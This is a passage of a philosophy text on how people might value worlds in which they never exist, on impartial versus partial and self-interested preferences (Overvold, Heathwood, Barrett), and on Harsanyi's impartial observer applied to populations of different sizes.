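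Handfield (2011) argues in *Absent Desires* that, other things being equal, having a satisfied desire is incommensurate with not having the desire at all, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. If having a satisfied taste for oysters were exactly as good as lacking the taste, slightly better oysters would make having it better. If the two are incommensurate, having the taste may still not be better after such a small improvement.

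A person who never exists has no desires, so it is natural to extend Handfield's view to whole lives and say that a life full of satisfied desires is incommensurate with never living. Handfield thinks his view has attractive implications for population ethics, where many people believe that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Broome objects that this kind of neutrality is "greedy", because a supposedly neutral addition can cancel out something bad. Suppose someone's life goes slightly worse, which makes the world worse, and a happy stranger also comes into existence. If adding the stranger leaves the world incommensurate with how it was before, the combined change may no longer count as making things worse. Handfield argues that his view avoids this problem.

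It is plausibly better not to have a craving than to have one and never satisfy it. If so, a life full of frustrated desires could be worse than never living, even though a life full of satisfied ones would not be better. In *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, Nebel tries to use conditional goods to explain how a miserable life could be worse than not existing without a happy life being better. He develops this explanation from a similar asymmetry in the value of early death.

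If a happy life and never living are incommensurate, a person can still prefer one to the other, but she can't justify her preference by saying that the one she prefers is better for her. The humanitarian doesn't need this justification, because she would give up her existence for the sake of other people.

### Putting both kinds of world on one scale

We still need to explain where the numbers for worlds without the agent could come from. Decision theorists usually derive such numbers from preferences among gambles, a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made standard. Suppose we give peace a value of 10 and war a value of 0 in worlds that contain a particular woman. To measure how much she values an armed truce, we look for a gamble between peace and war that she finds as attractive as a guaranteed truce. If the gamble gives peace a probability of 0.6, the truce has a value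 of 6.

To put a world without an agent on the same scale as worlds that include her, we would need to offer her a gamble in which one possible outcome is that she never existed. Nobody can do this, because she has to exist to receive the offer. A risky operation is no substitute, since a patient who dies in surgery has still existed.

Someone with false beliefs might think she had been offered the right kind of gamble. The highest fee a customer would pay Nolan's charlatan for a chance of erasure would show how the customer values a world without himself, but only if he believes the charlatan.

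The Prometheus case, in which a predictor creates only people he expects to take one box, is also an unreliable test of how someone values never existing. With the values used earlier, someone who chooses policies by their original probabilities should take one box if she values never existing at less than about 10.99, and both boxes if she values it at more. But someone who takes both boxes may be judging acts instead of policies, in which case her choice doesn't reveal that value.

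Jeffrey's theory is about how welcome a piece of news would be, so it does not require anyone to offer gambles. Let N be the proposition that the woman never existed, and let A be some proposition about a world she lives in, such as that she grew up under Axis rule. The desirability of the news that A or N is true is the average of their desirabilities, D(A) and D(N), weighted by her credences in them. If she has any doubt that she exists, we could work out D(N) from how she ranks "A or N" against other news. But if she is certain that she exists and not certain that A is false, the average is just D(A), whatever D(N) is. Nolan's proposal to allow conditional probabilities when the condition has probability 0 lets D(N) have a value, but it doesn't give N any weight in this average.

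We can also ask her about hypothetical cases, sometimes without using gambles. Suppose she says that a peaceful world without her would be as good, by her standards, as living under the armed truce. Ordinary gambles have already given the truce a value of 6, so the peaceful world without her is also worth 6. If she says only that it would be better than the truce and worse than living in peace, its value is between 6 and 10. More comparisons can narrow the range.

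This method doesn't work for Sadsack. He ranks every world without him above every world with him, so he can't find one of each that are equally good, and simple comparisons can establish only the order. If he values living in peace at 2, his values for peace and war without him could be 10 and 6, 3 and 2.5, or 1,000 and 999. To choose between these, he would have to consider a hypothetical gamble, such as a coin toss before his conception that decided whether he would live in peace or never exist.

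Such a gamble is hard to imagine without placing oneself in the world where one is supposed to be absent. Someone who pictures a soul waiting to be born and missing its turn is picturing a world in which she exists as a soul, and she may be responding to the soul's disappointment. A trustee who existed before her conception could accept the gamble on her behalf, but to follow her preferences the trustee would already need to know how she ranks the gamble, which is what we were trying to find out.

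Hypothetical preferences may also depend on which life a person has in mind when she answers. The woman in Bykvist's example would prefer never to have existed if she lived in Oxford, but would prefer to exist if she lived in Sweden. Each answer could be sincere and consistent with everything else she wanted at the time. We could use either answer to assign a number to the world without her, but the number would describe her preferences only in the life she was leading when we asked.

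## Impartial preferences over the worlds one lives in

Impartiality concerns how a ranking of worlds treats people relative to one another, and someone can be impartial about worlds in which her own life is among those at stake. Impartiality doesn't require her to be willing to give up her own existence for peace, or to care about histories she has no part in, although people with either attitude seem impartial.

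### Swapping lives

Suppose a world contains two people, Rosa with a welfare of 8 and Tom with a welfare of 2. We can write this world as (8, 2). In the world (2, 8), Rosa and Tom have swapped lives, and everything else is the same. Rosa is indifferent between the two worlds if she is impartial, but prefers (8, 2) if she is an egoist.

More generally, let π be any way of redistributing the lives in a world w among the people who live there, and let π(w) be the resulting world. A value function v is impartial if and only if

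v(π(w)) = v(w), for every world w and every redistribution π.

The table gives five value functions that Rosa might have.

| What Rosa cares about | (8, 2) | (2, 8) | (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own welfare | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Tom's welfare | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Total welfare | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The welfare of whoever is worst off | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Everyone's misery | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Only the last three are impartial. If Rosa cares only about Tom, people may call her selfless, but she isn't impartial, because she counts her own welfare for nothing. An impartial person may or may not value equality, and needn't even think welfare is a good thing, since someone who hates everybody equally is impartial.

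The definition assumes that a welfare of 8 means the same for Rosa as for Tom. This is a problem for people who think that well-being consists in satisfying preferences. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, point out that such a theory starts with a separate ranking for each person, and the two rankings don't obviously determine how one person's welfare compares with the other's. One solution, relative utilitarianism, rescales everyone's utilities so that each person's best outcome counts as 1 and worst as 0, and then adds them up. Karni and Weymark derive this theory partly from an impartiality condition for cases where two people have opposed preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. The rescaling assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone, which seems wrong if Rosa feels things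 deeply and Tom hardly minds what happens to him.

### Which person is "me"

Impartiality can also be defined for centred worlds, in which one person is marked as "me". If Rosa is impartial, it doesn't matter to her which of the people in a world she is. This means V(w, i) = V(w, j) for any two people i and j in world w, where V(w, i) is the value of being person i in w.

This condition is different from indifference to swaps, as the next table shows.

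| What the person wants | (8, 2), being Rosa | (8, 2), being Tom | (2, 8), being Rosa | (2, 8), being Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High welfare for herself | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| High welfare for Tom, whoever she is | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| To be Rosa, whatever Rosa's life is like | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| High total welfare | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Tom's devoted admirer doesn't mind who she is, but she does mind if Tom and Rosa swap lives. The person who just wants to be Rosa cares about who they are but not about the swap. A fully impartial agent must be indifferent to both, and of these three, only the person who wants high total welfare is.

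The admirer's preference is de dicto, since its object is a plain set of worlds. So a preference can be partial without referring to oneself as oneself.

One might doubt that Rosa can have any attitude to being Tom, given that she knows she is Rosa and couldn't have been anyone else. Greaves and Lederman discuss this with two diners, Makena, who prefers meat, and Laurence, who prefers fish. If Makena prefers being Makena and eating meat to being Laurence and eating fish, her preference is a ranking of centred worlds. It can't be about the proposition that Makena is Laurence, because that is obviously impossible. Alex Voorhoeve suggested that it is about what Makena would rather learn if she had such severe amnesia that she didn't know who she was. Greaves and Lederman think the amnesia is unnecessary. A sick woman can prefer being cured even if she knows she will stay sick, and in the same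 way Makena can rank being Laurence while knowing that she is Makena.

They add that everyday preferences usually hold the centre fixed. When we say Makena prefers meat to fish, we mean that she prefers being Makena and eating meat to being Makena and eating fish. She may still care whether she is Makena or Laurence. So most people's ordinary preferences don't settle whether those people are impartial.

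### The four combinations

A preference is interested or disinterested depending on which worlds it is about, and either kind can be partial or impartial depending on how it treats the people in those worlds.

| | Impartial | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| Interested | Wanting everyone in the world one lives in to receive equal treatment | Wanting to be the one with a welfare of 8 |
| Disinterested | Preferring peace to war in worlds without oneself, whoever lives there | Nolan's preference about his parents in a world where he is never conceived |

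A woman who wants equal treatment for everyone in the world she lives in has an interested attitude, because her wish comes true only in worlds that contain her. Her attitude is also impartial, because she has no view about who should occupy which position.

Nolan would much rather his parents lived happily without children than that kidnappers tortured them to death before his conception. An impartial person would have the same preference, since torture is bad for anybody. Nolan's preference is partial only if it depends on who the victims are. Suppose that in one world without him the kidnappers take his parents and leave another couple alone, and in a second they take the other couple and leave his parents alone. An impartial person would be indifferent between these worlds, but a loving son would presumably prefer the second.

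Nolan calls this sort of attitude a "personal" commitment and contrasts it with desires about larger matters, such as the affairs of one's nation, the progress of inquiry and the overall level of human happiness. This contrast differs somewhat from the one between partial and impartial attitudes, because a desire about a larger matter can still be partial. A patriot who wants his country to prosper in worlds where he was never born is partial, even though he has nothing to gain.

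### Impartial agents who disagree about worlds without them

Two impartial agents can agree about every world they live in and disagree about all the others. Suppose Rosa values each world that contains her by its total welfare. This leaves open her preferences about worlds without her. In one such world, Tom has 8 and a third person, Una, has 2. In another, both have 4. Rosa prefers the first if she goes by total welfare here too (10 to 8), and the second if she goes by the welfare of the worst-off person (4 to 2). She could also value every world without her at zero. Each of these value functions is impartial, because the definition requires only that swaps among the people who exist in a given world leave its value unchanged.

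A wider definition that also let people swap places with someone who doesn't exist would rule out this freedom. If Rosa takes Tom's place in the world where Tom has 8, Una has 2 and Rosa is absent, the result is a world where Rosa has 8, Una has 2 and Tom is absent. If Rosa must be indifferent to this change as well, she must rank the world without her equally with a world she lives in. The same argument works for any world with at least one person in it, so her ranking of the worlds she lives in would settle her ranking of all the others, except those with nobody in them.

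One example gives some support to the wider definition. A woman who wants equality in her own world but doesn't care what happens in worlds without her meets the narrow definition. Yet she gives herself a special role, because other people's lives matter to her only if she exists. She resembles Nolan's cosmic snob more than his humanitarian.

But the wider definition requires much more than fairness between people who share a world, because Rosa must also be indifferent between existing and being replaced by someone equally well off. It also assumes that somebody else could have had her place, which is doubtful if a life includes its origins and nobody could have had different parents. The narrow definition is enough to describe how impartially Rosa chooses, since she exists in every outcome of every option she has.

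### Overvold's test for self-interest

A self-interested preference is a preference that something happen because it is good for oneself. On Overvold's test, a desire counts only if its object requires the agent to exist at the time. He uses this test to define what is in a person's interest. An act is in her interest if and only if she would most want to do it were she fully aware of everything the available acts involve and lead to, and moved only by rational desires that pass the test.

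He also considered saying that self-interest consists only in pleasure and the avoidance of pain, which would make self-sacrifice easy to define. He rejected this because knowledge and achievement seem to be good for people too.

Overvold's best-known example is a father who most wants to send his four sons to an expensive college. His only real asset is a life insurance policy, so he kills himself and makes the death look like an accident. The sons get their education and lead happy lives. If a person's interest is whatever he most wants when fully informed, the father acted in his own interest, which is absurd. *Mark Overvold's Contribution to Philosophy* (1991) calls this objection devastating and Overvold's own proposal appealing.

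The test gives the right result for the father. His sons can attend college after he is dead, so his desire for this has no bearing on his self-interest. Most of his other desires presumably require him to stay alive, so dying was a sacrifice.

The test works less well for posthumous wishes. Barrett gives the example of wanting one's friends to visit one's grave. The test excludes this desire because the person no longer exists when the visits take place. But Overvold's reason for excluding a desire is that its object could obtain without the agent, and that reason doesn't apply here, because friends can't visit the grave of someone who never lived.

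If the test required only that the person exist at some time, it would count every interested desire, including the one about the grave. But if nobody could have had different parents, it would also count the father's desire that his sons go to college, because they could not do so if he had never existed. His death would then once again be in his own interest. Under the strict requirement about time, his death counts as a sacrifice, but the same requirement excludes the desire about the grave.

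The strict test wrongly counts some desires to help others, as well as the desire to do one's duty. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, gives the example of desiring that *I* help you learn to ride a bike, even if I have to buy you the bike at considerable cost to myself.

### Heathwood's unrestricted theory

Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, argues that we can explain the father's sacrifice without excluding any desires. He distinguishes two ways of using desires to decide which life is best for someone. On the view he calls Life Preferentism, we show the person his possible lives and ask which he prefers. On Desire Satisfactionism, we add up how well each life satisfies the desires he has during it.

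Only Life Preferentism implies that the father did what was best for himself. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that his sons' education satisfies a desire of strength 20 and that the distress of dying frustrates desires of strength 5. His shorter life then scores 15 from this point on. If he lives, he loses 20 through his disappointment about college, but he gets over it, and decades of ordinary satisfactions add 100, for a total of 80. By this count, the longer life is better for him even though he prefers the shorter one.

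Heathwood argues, against a possible objection, that a fully informed person would not always prefer the life that satisfies more of his desires. In his example, an evil genius offers a good Samaritan two options. In one, she lives in luxury and likes it, while everyone else is miserable. In the other, she toils and hates it, while everyone else flourishes, though she won't have any desire that they flourish. She knows the luxurious life would satisfy more of her desires but chooses the other because of what she cares about now.

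A different objection concerns sacrifices that do a person no later harm. Alice wants to go to a disco but spends her Friday night volunteering at a soup kitchen. She stays because, on balance, that is what she most wants. Heathwood denies that the soup kitchen therefore satisfies her desires better, because the relevant comparison is with the desires she *would have had* at the disco. There, she would probably have wanted to hear the next song and keep dancing with her partner. If instead she would have spent the whole evening wishing she were at the soup kitchen, he thinks it is no longer clear that staying away was a sacrifice.

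In his later paper on which desires matter for well-being, Heathwood accepts that this reply doesn't cover every case. If someone lets a friend have the last slice of pizza, loses no other satisfactions and never changes his mind, the theory implies that he did what was best for himself. So Heathwood now counts only desires that involve genuine attraction, where the prospect appeals to the person, and excludes mere dispositions to choose. The man craved the pizza, but giving it up didn't appeal to him. Because this restriction concerns how a person wants something, a desire for other people's welfare can still count.

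Mariqueo-Russell doubts that the restriction works. A parent may be enthusiastic about a sacrifice that will save her children from something terrible, but it is still a sacrifice. He proposes instead that desires don't always motivate in proportion to their strength, so a person who makes a sacrifice may be acting on the weaker of two desires.

Both of Heathwood's theories allow an impartial preference to contribute to a person's welfare. If Rosa has a heartfelt wish that everyone be treated equally, then equal treatment is good for her, just as a victory for her favourite team would be. Overvold's test rules this out, which Heathwood thinks is a mistake. Rosa's preference still isn't self-interested, because she doesn't want equality for the reason that it is good for her.

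### For whose sake

Barrett gives a more direct account of self-interest. He proposes that a desire has an object, a strength and a person for whose sake one has it, and he holds that something is good for a person to the extent that she wants it for her own sake.

The father wants his sons to go to college for their sake, so their education does not make up for his death. Someone who wants a stranger on a train to recover from an illness usually wants this for the stranger's sake, so the stranger's recovery does not make her own life better. But parents often want their children to do well partly for the parents' own sake. Barrett imagines a parent who says, "please wear a helmet for me". In such cases the child's safety is good for the parent, but Overvold's test can't give this result. Some desires, such as a wish for beauty in the world, may be for nobody's sake.

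The proposal would be circular if wanting something for Rosa's sake just meant wanting it because it is good for her, since it then couldn't explain what is good for her. Barrett answers that we can want something for a person's sake without wanting it because it is good for her. A parent may tell a grown-up child who is thriving on debauchery that he wants her to be a better person, for her own sake, even if it makes her worse off. Parents plausibly do say such things, although someone could reply that the parent is using a broader idea of what is good for a person.

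Barrett's account doesn't settle whether visits to a dead person's grave benefit her. She may well have wanted the visits for her own sake, but perhaps satisfying a desire can't benefit someone who no longer has it. Barrett is inclined to think so, but he counts it as an advantage of his account that people who disagree can still accept it.

On Barrett's account, even an impartial preference can be self-interested. Two women might both prefer equal societies to unequal ones and not mind who occupies which position. One wants equality for everybody's sake, while the other wants it for her own, because she can't bear living in an unequal society. Their value functions could be identical and impartial, but only the second woman's preference is self-interested.

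The account also allows a disinterested preference to be for one's own sake, like the suffering man's wish that he had never been born. Overvold's test excludes this wish because it could be satisfied only if the man had never existed.

### Harsanyi's observer

The economist John Harsanyi proposed a way to derive impartial preferences from concern for one's own prospects. He sketched the argument in a few lines in 1953 and returned to it in 1955, according to *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018). *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark, 1980) examines it along with two other defences of utilitarianism by Harsanyi.

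Harsanyi imagines an observer who is comparing societies. The observer knows what it is like to occupy each position in each society, including what the person there wants, but has an equal chance of occupying any of them. If there are n people and the observer follows the standard theory of choice under risk, the value of a society is

(1/n) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ),

where u₁ is the utility of the first person, and so on. A forum post, *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, quotes Harsanyi's own description of this as the "arithmetical mean of the utilities of all individuals in the society".

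In terms of centred worlds, the observer treats a world as a lottery over its centres. An egoist who knows that she is Rosa values (8, 2) at 8 and (2, 8) at 2. If she has an equal chance of being Rosa or Tom, she values each at 5. Her ignorance makes her ranking impartial, although she still cares only about her own welfare.

The equal chances make this ranking impartial. In the 1955 paper, Harsanyi also proved a theorem about adding up people's utilities that doesn't involve an observer. As the forum post explains, this theorem allows some people to count for more than others. If Rosa counted twice as much as Tom, (8, 2) would be worth 18 and (2, 8) would be worth 12. The theorem therefore needs a further assumption of equality to guarantee an impartial ranking.

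Whether the observer is indifferent between (8, 2) and (5, 5) depends on what the numbers measure. If they measure the observer's utility for each position, the observer is indifferent, since both have a mean of 5. If they measure welfare and the observer dislikes risk, the utility of each position might be the square root of its welfare. Then (8, 2) has a mean utility of about 2.12 and (5, 5) about 2.24, so the observer prefers (5, 5). Greaves and Lederman note that philosophers and economists dispute whether differences in this kind of utility correspond to differences in well-being.

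It may also matter who the observer is. Makena might prefer a quiet life as Laurence to an adventurous one as herself, while Laurence might prefer the adventurous life as Makena to the quiet one as himself. Harsanyi held that everybody would ultimately rank such alternatives alike. Greaves and Lederman think this is false, at least if being fully informed and rational means only having the facts and being consistent. Impartial observers could then disagree, and one would need some way of combining their rankings.

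### What the observer assumes about existence

The observer's chances of being the various members of a society add up to 1, so he is certain to be somebody. This assumption is harmless if the societies he compares have the same members. Greaves and Lederman similarly assume in their formal model, for simplicity, that everyone exists in every world.

The observer is certain to be somebody in each world he considers, but that person need not be Rosa. He can consider a world that contains only Tom and Una, in which he would have an equal chance of being either. Rosa could therefore use his point of view to rank worlds that don't contain her. She would be imagining living in each of those worlds as someone she could never have been. But she need not share the observer's ranking. She may agree that he would choose the happier of two such worlds and still have no preference between them herself.

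The assumption matters when societies differ in size. Suppose the observer compares a world of 10 people, each with a welfare of 8, to a world of 30 people, each with a welfare of 5. If he is certain to exist in whichever world he chooses, he expects a welfare of 8 in the smaller world and 5 in the larger, so he prefers the smaller.

Now suppose that he might be any of 30 possible people. All of them exist in the larger world, but only 10 exist in the smaller one. If never existing counts as 0, the values are

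smaller world: (10/30) × 8 + (20/30) × 0 = 2.67, approximately

larger world: (30/30) × 5 = 5.

He now prefers the larger world. The certain observer compares average welfare, while this one in effect compares total welfare, 80 against 150, because both totals are divided by 30. The number of possible people does not affect the ranking, provided it is finite and large enough to include everyone in both worlds. With 300 possible people, the values would be about 0.27 and 0.5.

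The observer's preference depends on the value he gives to never existing. If that value is c instead of 0, the smaller world is worth (80 + 20c)/30, which equals the value of the larger world when c is 3.5. If c is higher, he prefers the smaller world again, because he would rather take a two-in-three chance of never existing than have a life at 5.

It is hard to say what should determine the value of c. No centred world represents being nobody, so the usual framework has no such option for the observer to rank. Measuring his attitude to it would require offering him a gamble on never existing, which is impossible. So the 0 in this example is a stipulation about how to compare populations, and calling it the observer's preference doesn't independently support it.

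Both versions also have results that many people dislike. An observer who is certain to exist prefers a world with one person at 9 to the one with ten people at 8. An observer who may not exist, and who counts not existing as 0, prefers a thousand people at 0.1 to those ten, because the totals are 100 and 80. Derek Parfit called the second kind of conclusion "repugnant". Both observers are impartial, since neither cares which people occupy which positions, so impartiality gives no reason to choose one over the other.

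The choice between them can affect what a real person does. Suppose Rosa is helping to plan a settlement that will have either 10 members at 8 or 30 members at 5. She will be a member either way, so her attitude to worlds without her is irrelevant. But if she wants to choose as an impartial observer would, she has to decide whether that observer is certain to exist. If he is, she should plan for 10 people. If he may be any of 30 possible people and absence counts as 0, she should plan for 30. The value the observer gives to his own absence therefore determines how much it matters to Rosa's choice that 20 other people never exist.
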